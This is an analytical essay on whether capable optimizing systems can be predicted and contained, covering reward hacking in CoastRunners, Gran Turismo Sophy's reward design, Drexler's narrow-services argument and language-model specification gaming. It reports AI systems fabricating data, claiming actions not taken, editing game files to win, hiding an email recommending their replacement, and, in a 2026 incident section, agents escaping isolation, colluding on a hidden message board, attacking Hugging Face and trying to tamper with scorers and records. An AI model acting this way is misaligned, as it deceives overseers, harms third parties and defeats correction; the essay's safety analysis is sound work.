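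Someone has to inspect the successes to find the harmful ones. If one in fifty is harmful, you would need to inspect 149 randomly chosen successes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful case, assuming you recognize it.

These numbers are invented. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured something similar for three general language models from 2025 in *Beyond Task Completion*. The models did customer-service tasks for a simulated airline and shop from τ-bench, a benchmark that mainly checks whether each task ended correctly. The team then had GPT-5 read the full transcripts and look for six kinds of violation, including breaking company policy, misstating it, inventing data, and claiming actions the model hadn't taken.

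| Model and task | Success rate | Success rate without violations | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

A shop that chose between Kimi and Mistral by success rate would have picked Mistral, which completed far fewer tasks without a violation.

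The judge was one of the three language models under test. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes it flagged and agreed with it on about 94 percent. That check catches false alarms but not violations the judge missed.

A violation isn't necessarily a harm, though. Misdescribing a refund rule disqualified a success just as breaking the rule did. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a successor to the same benchmark. But one frequent violation was writing to the customer and calling a software tool in the same message, which broke the protocol but probably hurt nobody. The studies show that runs counted as successes can include a lot of rule-breaking, but they don't measure how much of it does damage.

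### Winning by unwanted means

Narrow systems have produced the same problem for years. In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in simulated F-16 combat. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that an agent from Heron Systems came first among eight programs and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

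According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the agent would turn straight towards its opponent, fire its gun as the two closed, and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training contests, rules normally forbid Air Force and Navy pilots to face off like this or come within 500 feet of each other. The rules are meant to prevent accidents, but they also make sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

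The tactic was excellent by the contest's own measure. The agent scored 213 kills against other programs and died 16 times. The human pilot had watched the earlier rounds, so he knew roughly what was coming and tried to evade it, but he never got to fire. An observer could have predicted both the result and the general tactic, and the tactic would still be unacceptable on a training flight with people in both aircraft. Whether it would also be a fault in war is less clear, because the 500-foot limit is a training rule. DARPA's program manager cautioned that the agent had beaten the pilot in a "limited environment".

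Unlike the Heron agent, which pursued the win, an older program that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners didn't pursue the race result. OpenAI used *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a program by trial and error towards actions that earn more of a numerical reward. The reward was the game's score, which players raise by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 percent more than human players on average without finishing the race.

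A forecast that this agent would get a high score was right, but the agent did not finish. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

DeepMind (2020) classes the points for hitting targets as a *shaping reward*, an intermediate reward that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, this means that each shaping reward equals the change in some measure of the agent's position, so it is negative when the measure falls. An agent that goes round in a circle then earns a total of zero from these rewards. CoastRunners gave points for every target and deducted none for going backwards.

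How often can a stand-in for the real goal go wrong like this? *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two reward functions *unhackable* if raising the expected reward under one can never lower it under the other. The paper proves that, over all policies that may randomize, this holds only if one of the functions is constant. (Two functions that rank every policy identically are an obvious exception.)

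An example with three possible actions shows why randomizing matters:

| Policy | Measured reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 1 | 5 |
| Always C | 2 | 6 |
| C 60% of the time, A 40% | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The three actions rank in the same order by measured reward and by true value. But a system that switches from always choosing B to the mixture of A and C raises its measured reward from 1 to 1.2 and lowers the true value from 5 to 3.6.

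The theorem shows only that some improvement in the measured reward would sacrifice something you value. Training may not find that improvement, although it did find one in the lagoon. Here, always choosing C is best by both measures, so a system that found the best policy would do no damage.

People who use automated search in mathematics still run into this. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeatedly editing them and keeping those that score well on a test the user supplies. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that the choice of verifier, the program that does the scoring, strongly affects the quality of AlphaEvolve's results. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports that the most time-consuming part of the project was revising the scoring and related choices until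 they matched the intended mathematical goal. Some apparently perfect scores came from weak tests or faulty scoring, and the researchers needed readable displays of the results to notice these problems.

### Are most paths to a goal bad?

Yampolskiy is the most pessimistic, writing that there are infinitely many paths to every desirable state of the world and that the great majority are "completely undesirable and unsafe". If he is right, we can predict that a system will reach its goal and still know very little about whether the path it takes will be acceptable.

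He doesn't say how to count the paths, and when there are infinitely many, "majority" has no meaning without a way to count them. The claim also can't hold for every goal. For example, most sequences of chess moves that end in checkmate are clumsy, but none of them injures anyone.

A capable system chooses its path by score, not at random, so whether the best-scoring path is bad matters much more than the proportion of paths that are bad. Suppose a delivery robot has five safe routes that take 30 minutes and one through a school playground that takes 29. Only one route in six is bad, but a robot that minimizes time will always take it. If there were instead 99 dangerous routes and one safe one, and the safe one were the fastest, the same robot would never take a dangerous route.

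Harmful shortcuts will often score well if the measure ignores the harm, because the system gets credit for their benefits and loses no points for the damage. This seems to me a better reason for concern than the number of paths to the result. The problem also depends on the objective, which people can change.

Yudkowsky's position comes closer to this, since he holds that you can't predict where a player will steer without knowing the player's preferences. For safety, you need to know the system's preferences about more than the measured result. You trust the friend driving you to the airport partly because you know they would rather you missed the flight than run somebody over. You know the delivery robot minimizes time, but you have no reason to think anything else affects its choice.

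Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make 100 percent safe AI impossible, though he thinks safer AI is achievable. The checkers proof shows that the inability to predict moves doesn't establish this by itself. The proof could provide a guarantee against losing because losing is precisely defined in checkers. A comparable guarantee of safety would need an equally precise definition of the harms to avoid.

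The obvious reply to both writers is to specify acceptable means in the objective. If the system's preferences cover how it reaches the goal, its individual choices can remain unpredictable without being unsafe. Car racing is a good test of this because a driver can gain a lot by driving in unacceptable ways.

### A racing agent with penalties

Sony AI built Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that plays the racing game Gran Turismo. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent's training and its races against people. On 2 July 2021, it beat the lap times of three top drivers, each on a different track. The same day, four copies of it lost a team race 86–70 to four of the world's best drivers.

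Penalties were a key reason for the loss, according to *Sony's racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)*. One of the drivers, Takuma Miyazono, recalled that the agent entered corners so aggressively that it pushed people off the track. Peter Wurman, who led the project, told Gran Turismo's website that the whole team had underestimated how hard sportsmanship would be.

Human judges, called stewards, decide which drivers deserve a penalty for a collision, and they consider the context. In Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On*, the researcher Alisa Devlic says that the team had neither precise rules nor a dataset of decisions from which the agent could learn. So the designers had to write the etiquette into the reward themselves. They built it from eight parts, though no track used all of them:

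| Part of the reward | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Progress | Paid for distance along the track, but only while on course |
| Leaving the course | Penalty that grew with speed |
| Hitting a wall | Penalty that grew with speed and time in contact |
| Tyre slip | Penalty for sliding |
| Passing | Paid for ground gained on nearby cars, charged for ground lost |
| Any collision | Fixed penalty, whoever was at fault |
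| Hitting a car from behind | Penalty that grew with the difference in speed |
| Unsporting collision | Extra penalty, on the fastest track only |

Several of these reward terms close a loophole in another. Rewarding progress alone would have encouraged cutting corners, so the agent earned nothing while off course and was also penalised. The progress reward also gave it a reason to stay behind a fast opponent rather than risk a crash, so the team added the passing bonus. But a fixed bonus for each pass would have allowed an exploit like the boat's in the lagoon, since the agent could drop back and pass the same car repeatedly. The designers foresaw this and based the bonus on distance. If the agent goes from 10 metres behind an opponent to 5 metres ahead, it earns reward for 15 metres, and it loses the same amount if it falls back again.

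Penalizing collisions was harder. When the team tried penalizing the agent according to blame, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive, so the team penalized every collision, regardless of fault. On Sarthe, the fastest track, simply raising that penalty made the agent very timid.

A single collision penalty can fail to deter reckless passes while discouraging fair ones. In an invented example, a reckless pass gains 30 points and has a 50 percent chance of causing a collision. A fair pass gains 15 points and has a 30 percent chance of contact, because the other driver may brake unexpectedly. The reckless pass gains points on average unless the penalty is at least 60 points, but the fair one stops doing so at 50. No single penalty can therefore deter the reckless pass without also deterring the fair one. With a general penalty of 30 points and an extra 40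 for unsporting collisions, the reckless pass loses 5 points on average and the fair one gains 6. Wurman and colleagues added an extra penalty of this kind at Sarthe.

A penalty discourages a reckless move but doesn't rule it out. If the reckless pass gained 50 points, it would again be worth taking despite the penalty.

The agent needed suitable practice opponents as well as a sensible reward. People sometimes brake early for difficult corners, but copies of the agent don't, so an agent that had raced only against copies would run into the back of a human driver and get a penalty. The team therefore trained it against a mix of earlier agents and the game's slower built-in drivers. Training against the built-in drivers alone made the agent too aggressive, while training against an aggressive opponent made it less competitive.

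People also chose which version raced. The agent's behaviour kept varying as training continued, so a committee compared saved versions using statistics and video, and then test drivers raced against the finalists. The good behaviour came partly from the objective and partly from rejecting versions that behaved badly.

In the rematch on 21 October 2021, the agent's team won 104–52. Miyazono said the agent now left just enough room when two cars entered a corner side by side. It still received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, where the human team got one penalty and two warnings.

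The team had also enlarged the network and changed the opponents since July, so the rematch alone doesn't show that the penalties made the difference. Better evidence comes from a separate test in which the team removed parts of the collision penalty and trained the agent again. The agent became notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers found it much too unsportsmanlike. Including how the agent should race in its objective did work here, to roughly the standard of the human drivers that day.

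It worked under favourable conditions, though. Crashes in a simulator did no damage, expert judges were available, and the team could lose in July and try again in October. Even then, the objective didn't cover everything. Wurman later told Digital Trends that the agent sometimes put two tyres in the grass, which the game allows but a driver couldn't quite do in a real race car. The team then changed the agent to keep it between the lines more.

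### Asking a language model to write the rules

Writing the objective is laborious, but a language model trained on a lot of text about racing might be able to do it. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They told GPT-4o, in a single sentence, that the agent should win races while obeying the standard rules and showing good sportsmanship. GPT-4o wrote several reward functions, the team trained agents on the most promising ones, and a model that can interpret video helped pick the best agent. One of the researchers then wrote comments on that agent's driving, and the cycle repeated, four times in all.

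The team needed its own measure of good conduct to test the final agents. Time in contact with other cars was not enough, because some agents gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, which the game's controls allow. So the team also counted time off the course and disqualified any agent that did worse on either measure than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

With the researcher's comments, all ten final agents stayed within both limits, and three of them finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments, only three stayed within the limits. One of the ten also beat GT Sophy's average placing, so the automatic version could produce a fast and acceptable driver, but not reliably. The language model's training covered sportsmanship and a lot about racing, but most of the agents still needed a person to watch them drive and describe what was wrong.

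Ma and colleagues also asked ten people familiar with the game to compare pairs of agents by the same one-sentence instruction. They agreed with one another 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Even an objective that perfectly captured one person's idea of a well-driven race would rank the agents differently than another person would in about one comparison in five.

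## Does a narrow domain limit what a system can surprise us with?

GT Sophy's designers didn't foresee that it would put two tyres in the grass, but they could be sure that it would never act outside the game. A system is *containable* if an observer can list or bound its whole range of possible actions, even without knowing which one it will take.

An amateur who mispredicts half of Stockfish's moves can still list every move it could make. A move is specified by a starting square and a finishing square, so there are at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 possibilities on any turn (slightly more if you count the choice of piece when a pawn reaches the far end). The amateur also knows from the rules that a bishop that starts on a light square will never stand on a dark one, however deeply Stockfish searches.

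Here, "containable" refers only to the range of things a system can do. Yudkowsky uses the related term "cognitively uncontainable" more broadly, applying it to Deep Blue simply because you can't predict its moves.

A domain is *rich* if it is too large to search fully and its known rules don't let us rule out unexpected ways to reach a goal. Abstract chess is far too large to search fully, but it isn't rich, because its rules exclude every way of winning except through legal moves.

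A list of possible outputs is useful for safety only if you also know what those outputs can do. Chess moves are harmless because they only rearrange pieces, but even a system with two possible outputs could be dangerous if one of them opened a dam. A language model that writes 100-word replies from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies. You can describe that set exactly, but nobody can predict what each reply would lead a reader or a computer to do.

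### Drexler's argument for narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that narrow tasks tend to produce narrow systems. He pictures advanced AI as many services that each do a bounded task, rather than as a single general agent. Developing new services is one of those tasks.

He argues from engineering that a system optimized for one task will lack unrelated abilities. Just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route. Abilities that don't help with the task still use memory, training time and computation, so developers who want good performance without wasting resources will remove them. If he is right, stronger optimization makes a system easier to contain.

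Drexler attaches two conditions. The objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, so that the system gains nothing from distant or long-term effects. The measure of success must penalize resource use and unintended effects that matter to people. He considers these conditions natural for AI services.

A system with a narrow subject can still have an unbounded objective. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalls Marvin Minsky's remark that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the universe's resources into computers. More computing could always improve its play a little, so the objective of perfect chess sets no limit on how much it should acquire. A program that has two hours on its clock and must pay for every processor has much less incentive to acquire more.

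The table uses an invented example to show the effect of each kind of charge. It gives the net value of four abilities to the developers of a translation service, who keep an ability if its value is positive.

| Ability | No charges | Charge for computing | Double charge for computing | Charges for computing and side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Knowledge of politics | 6 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
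| Route planning | 0 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Flattering the people who rate translations | 3 | 1 | −1 | −4 |

Without charges, the developers have no reason to remove route planning. A charge for computing leads them to remove it, as Drexler expects, but flattery remains because it raises the ratings by more than the charge for it. Doubling the charge removes flattery too, along with the knowledge of politics the service needs to translate news. Only the charge for side effects removes flattery and keeps that knowledge, and it works only if somebody has noticed the flattery and set a charge for it.

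So pressure to save resources removes abilities that are useless for the task, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. Drexler's claim allows for this. He writes that a service might perform tasks that nobody knows about, but that those tasks won't be both resource-intensive and irrelevant to its external objectives. They could still be resource-intensive if they are relevant, or irrelevant if they use few resources.

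### Knowing what a system lacks

Drexler also argues that you can know some of what a system lacks without understanding its internal workings. Information absent from its inputs, both in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. A system can infer things nobody told it, but only within limits. No one could work out a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that included no language. Abilities far from the task will also be absent, so you don't need to inspect a vision system to know that it can't prove theorems.

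This is convincing for a program like AlphaZero, which trained on games against itself and so couldn't have learned who Kasparov is. It is less convincing for a system trained on a lot of ordinary text. Drexler himself warned in 2015 that how much a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

Some narrow skills may also require broad training. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports experiments on an artificial task in which some skills build on others. Networks sometimes had to train on a wide range of data to learn a narrow skill, because the easier skills served as steps towards the harder ones. The abilities in the table therefore can't always be trained separately.

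Drexler's 2019 report offers a way around this, which is to train a broad system first and then extract a compact specialist from it. He thinks this can be easier than teaching the specialist from experience. But *On the creation of narrow AI* also found that a network's skills often aren't confined to parts that can be removed. The paper investigated a training penalty that aligns the wanted skills with removable parts and makes the network unlearn the others. This suggests that developers can deliberately remove abilities from a system, but shouldn't assume that ordinary training will do so.

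Language models have since complicated his picture, as he acknowledged after the release of GPT-4. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but one general technology could translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. He still thought the services model fitted how people used language models, because developers adapt them to particular roles through further training and instructions, and remain under pressure to make them small and fast. But he also wrote that a language model can readily play the part of a dangerous agent if somebody prompts it to, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

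This concession affects the argument a great deal because a translation service that contains a general model has a narrow task but retains the abilities that Drexler expected optimization to remove.

### Tic-tac-toe in the physical world

Before the 2019 report appeared, Yudkowsky had raised a different difficulty, that even a small game runs on a computer in the physical world. In his example, a program playing tic-tac-toe switches its transistors so that they work as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. A list of the program's possible actions as "at most nine squares" would not include that offer.

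Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an unfinished page, gives a similar list for chess. A player in a real game could annoy the opponent, bribe the referee, or swap the pieces when nobody is looking. The page proposes assuming that nearly every superintelligence has at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable in Yudkowsky's broader sense. The exceptions are systems whose options are no more complicated than those of an oracle that only reports whether a mathematical statement is provable from standard axioms.

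Every chess computer is physically connected to the world outside the game, but that doesn't mean it can use the connection. Arbital gives the example of throwing a pebble on Earth, which changes the pebble's gravitational pull on the moon but seems useless for controlling anything there. To act outside the game, a system needs a connection it can exploit and some process for finding out how.

Stockfish can't plan to bribe a referee while it is playing, because its search only generates legal moves and evaluates the resulting positions, which don't represent the referee. A superintelligence that understood computers and people could plan the bribe, but Stockfish could only produce it by accident.

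Accidents of this kind can still happen during development. Suppose programmers test new versions of a chess engine by playing them against old ones on a shared computer. A version that happened to slow down its opponent's program would win more games, and the programmers might keep it without knowing why it won. The testing would have selected for slowing the opponent, even though nothing in the engine represented the other program.

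### The circuit that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar case in an electronics laboratory. The goal was to build an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, that ran at 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors engineers normally use to set the timing.

Layzell used an *evolutionary algorithm*, a program that generates many designs, scores them, and makes new ones by combining and altering the best. Each design specified which of a board's electronic switches to close to connect its ten transistors. The algorithm scored each design on the physical circuit, not in a simulation.

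Layzell's scoring rule rewarded a steady frequency close to the target. Preliminary experiments that rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation had failed because random circuits almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded any strong output signal, even noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. When the researchers examined them, they found weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuits had apparently picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. The signals were steady enough during the test's 2-millisecond sampling period to score well.

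Other circuits depended on the laboratory in different ways. Some stopped working when the researchers unplugged the oscilloscope used to measure them, because it provided a path to zero volts. Others stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

The experimenters could in principle have listed every setting of the switches, but not what each setting would do in that room, so the limited set of designs did not put a bound on the behaviour. This supports Yudkowsky's point that a narrow task can take place in a rich domain. It also shows that a system doesn't need to be intelligent to surprise us, since ten transistors contain no knowledge of radio.

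Drexler's rule about absent information still holds in this example, because the radio waves were among the circuit's inputs, even though the experimenters hadn't counted them. But to apply the rule, you need to know everything that reaches the system, and a physical device can receive many inputs that nobody intended.

The experiment did not meet Drexler's conditions, because the scoring rule measured only the circuit's output and did not penalize using components or depending on other equipment. A penalty for components alone could have made matters worse, since amplifying an existing signal may take fewer transistors than generating one, and the nearby computer would not have counted as a component. A penalty on resources narrows a system only if it also covers the resources available in the system's surroundings.

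Simulation would have kept the radio waves out. Bird and Layzell explain that the person who writes a simulation decides in advance which parts of the environment can affect the system. They regard this as a disadvantage, since they wanted evolution to invent new kinds of sensors. It is an advantage for containment, but the simulation may not match the real circuit. When Layzell simulated the successful oscillators, including all the stray electrical effects he expected in the real circuits, they failed to oscillate.

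The surprise was also limited because the circuits, though they exploited their surroundings, had no evident means of changing them. For example, there was no reason to worry that an amplifier would switch on more computers to get a stronger signal.

### General models in lost positions

A general language model can act on its surroundings if it has the tools. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in 2025 that some language models told to win at chess tampered with the game instead of just playing it.

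Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, tried the same idea with tic-tac-toe. He gave three language models, o1, o3-mini and r1, a description of a game in which six squares were full and the model had the next move. All three possible moves lose against good play, because the opponent needs only one more square to complete either diagonal. The description also listed files that it said the model could edit, including ones that stored the board and controlled the opponent.

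As a problem in abstract tic-tac-toe, this is about as predictable as a game can be. There are three legal moves, and the result is the same for all of them. Malmqvist measured how often the models proposed to edit a file instead:

| Instruction to the model | o1 | o3-mini | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the description | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Do anything to win | 28% | 62% | 36% |
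| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 80% | 81% |

A conventional tic-tac-toe program in the same position would have picked one of the three squares and lost. The language models could propose other actions because they understood what the files were for. That understanding had nothing to do with tic-tac-toe, which shows that a system can be given a narrow task without being narrow itself.

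The results are much weaker evidence about what models do when nobody encourages them. When simply told to win, two of the three models never proposed an edit. Telling a model to be creative when the position looks hopeless comes close to asking for one. The description also listed the extra actions, so the models didn't discover them, and there was no real game in which to carry them out. When another instruction told the models never to consider a losing move, they chose to leave the game in 51 to 66 percent of trials, which was arguably the only way to obey.

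Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested newer general models on a wider range of narrow tasks. *Specification gaming* means scoring well through actions that the developers or users didn't intend. Every leading model they tested did this at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. In a data-entry task, for example, the model had to summarize several articles, but one of the files was empty. The checking program only checked whether the answer was in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and made up the missing summary.

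Another setting shows why limiting a model to a few actions isn't enough. The model reads a user's emails and marks each one "read" or "ignore". One email, from a colleague, recommends replacing the model with a better assistant. With only two possible actions, the model is perfectly containable, but it could still use one of them to hide the recommendation from the user.

To score this setting, the team compared how often a model ignored that email with how often it ignored a similar one about different software, and counted negative differences as zero. Chance alone will therefore give some models a positive score even if they treat the two emails alike, so a low score is weak evidence that a model treats them differently.

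The most relevant result for Drexler's argument comes from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who compared four pairs of models. Developers had made the second model in each pair from the first, using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and the second gamed the tests 32 to 170 percent more often. The training included bounded tasks, namely mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The result runs against Drexler's expectation that stronger optimization on such tasks will sharpen a system's focus.

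Part of this increase may reflect ability alone, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in complicated tasks to cheat. The comparison also doesn't contradict Drexler's argument as he stated it. A checker that rewards only correct answers doesn't penalize the way a model obtains them, so his conditions didn't hold. But the comparison suggests that bounded tasks without those penalties can have the opposite effect from the one he describes.

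### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious example so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each task was narrow, requiring an *agent*, a running copy of a model with tools for acting on a computer, to exploit a particular weakness in a given program and retrieve hidden data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

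METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately.

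Some of the tasks may have had no known solution. OpenAI says that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. This resembles Malmqvist's lost position, although here the agents carried out their plans and had to find the extra actions themselves.

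The agents had quickly found a general way to obtain the hidden data without doing the tasks properly, so they didn't need the attack to get the answers. Greenblatt reports that their most common reason for joining it was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. They assumed the scorer would reject answers they had clearly cheated to get, but OpenAI's version didn't check how they had got an answer, and their effort didn't improve their scores.

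Both the agents' particular choices and the range of their behaviour surprised an expert. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had wrong when she joined the investigation. She had expected a few agents that broke out separately and perhaps came across one another's notes by chance. She hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks so that others could learn something, or to try to alter the records of what they had done. This is an imperfect test of prediction, because she had incomplete public information about something that had already happened. Still, she misjudged what kind of event it was even though she knew which company had been attacked.

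Drexler's argument gives little reason to expect containment here. The agents ran on general models and did the damage with the ability the evaluation required. Pressure to use fewer resources can't remove a system's skill at breaking into software when that is its task. The tests also didn't effectively penalize resource use or side effects. OpenAI says the agents mainly responsible used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, and only the answer was scored.

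Drexler's warning that some arrangements of stable, well-optimized components could behave in unexpected ways as a group does fit this case. On the message board, any agent could use what another had found, so each agent's range of actions grew with every discovery. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began because models generalized from training in which they were supposed to work together to tasks where developers had meant to exclude cooperation.

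The incident supports Yudkowsky's claim that a narrow task can have a way out into a much larger world, though this one was less exotic than his radio. The agents went through ordinary software that OpenAI had connected to their test environment so they could install packages. OpenAI had checked the environment beforehand but didn't know about all the weaknesses in that software.

The circumstances were also unusual because OpenAI was running these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests. This is the company's own figure, and a low rate per agent is less reassuring when there are many agents. If the rate fell from 50 percent to 0.5 percent, you would still expect six out of 1,200 agents to compromise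 infrastructure. In July, the other agents were able to copy what a few had discovered.

OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward a model for stopping when a task is broken. These changes move its training closer to Drexler's conditions by penalizing unwanted ways of completing a task, and they also show that those conditions hadn't arisen naturally.

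### Narrow tasks and narrow systems

The three kinds of system differ in more than intelligence:

| | Chess engine | Evolved circuit | General model given a narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | A few thousand possible moves, all with known effects | A fixed set of switch settings, with effects nobody had listed | Whatever its tools and connections allow |
| Off-task ability | Practically none | None by design, but sensitive to stray signals | Broad, including programming and planning |
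| Contact with the world | Almost none during play | Direct physical contact during every test | Possibly files, networks, people and other agents |

The chess engine is the best example in Drexler's favor. It is superhuman and its internal workings can be opaque, yet you can still be confident that it will do nothing but play chess. But it supports his point about absent information better than his point about optimization. Stockfish never had an ability to write emails for cost pressure to remove. Its programmers gave it only a board and legal moves, so it stayed narrow.

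The evolved circuit and the general models both fall outside his conditions, so neither refutes him, but they make those conditions look harder to meet. In the laboratory, the resources that mattered were ones nobody had thought to count. In OpenAI's tests, the developers had reasons to use a general model, let it reason for a long time and score only its answers, and other developers will often have similar reasons.

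A general model can be contained if its connection to the world is narrow enough. Suppose you ask one to play chess, and a separate program accepts only the names of two squares, rejects illegal moves and ignores everything else. As long as that program works and the model has no other connections, you can list the model's possible actions as easily as Stockfish's. If the model can also access the files that store the game, the list no longer covers everything it can do, even though its task is still to win at chess. Chess doesn't require that access, but many tasks people want general models to do, such as fixing software or managing email, require something like it.

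## Can people check an answer they could not have predicted?

A program that passes a model's chess moves to the board only has to check that each move is legal. Checking that a move is good is much harder, as AlphaGo's move 37 showed. For some other kinds of answer, people can be almost certain a result is right even though they could not have found it themselves.

Factoring is an example of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. To find two primes whose product is 8,051, you could divide by each prime in turn until the 23rd, 83, leaves no remainder. If somebody gives you the answer, 83 × 97, you can check it with one multiplication. For the product of two ten-digit primes, the same search takes at least 50 million divisions, but you can check the answer on paper with about a hundred single-digit multiplications and some addition. There are faster ways to factor, but as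 the numbers grow, every published method for ordinary computers slows down more than multiplication does. The check doesn't depend on who found the factors or how, so a lucky guess by RandomBlue would be as good as a superintelligence's answer if the multiplication came out right.

You can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, but a Go move doesn't come with everything you need to check it. AlphaGo's Move 37 was good only if Black could answer each of White's replies, and each reply after that, and nobody has a short demonstration that Black could. Developers can train systems to provide more of what a checker needs, but for some questions a short demonstration may not exist.

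### Algorithms that anyone can test

In 2023 DeepMind's AlphaDev, which was based on AlphaZero, found faster routines for sorting very short lists. In one routine for three numbers, A, B and C, the existing code computed the smallest of the three. AlphaDev's version computed only the smaller of A and B. This works because an earlier step has already made sure B is no larger than C, but it looks like a mistake if you don't notice that step. DeepMind compared this shortcut to move 37.

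A programmer can check AlphaDev's sorting routines without trusting AlphaDev, by testing every order in which the numbers can arrive. Testing the orders is enough because a routine that only compares and copies numbers treats 1, 2, 3 the same way as 10, 20, 30. Counting ties, there are 13 possible orders for three numbers and 541 for five.

In what Hassabis calls its "Move 37 moment", AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers. It uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed by a method from 1969. You can check the method by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication. Each of the two grids has 16 entries, and so does the answer, which gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients to compare. Each coefficient is a sum of 48 terms, and a laptop can compute all of the roughly 197,000 terms in a moment.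 This check proves that the method works, but not that 47 multiplications are too few, because that is a claim about every possible method.

### Proofs too long to read

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so nobody can test every case. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the first version had problems, and the argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages. It passed a complete formal check only in November 2026.

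A *formal proof* breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small part of it, the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Because this checking takes no mathematical talent, the kernel can check a proof by a far better mathematician than the people who programmed it.

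In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an unreleased model, each with a proof in Lean, which a computer can check. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. They came from a test in which OpenAI gave a model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of these results had no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of those could contain errors.

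A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine reports that about a third had one when OpenAI announced them.

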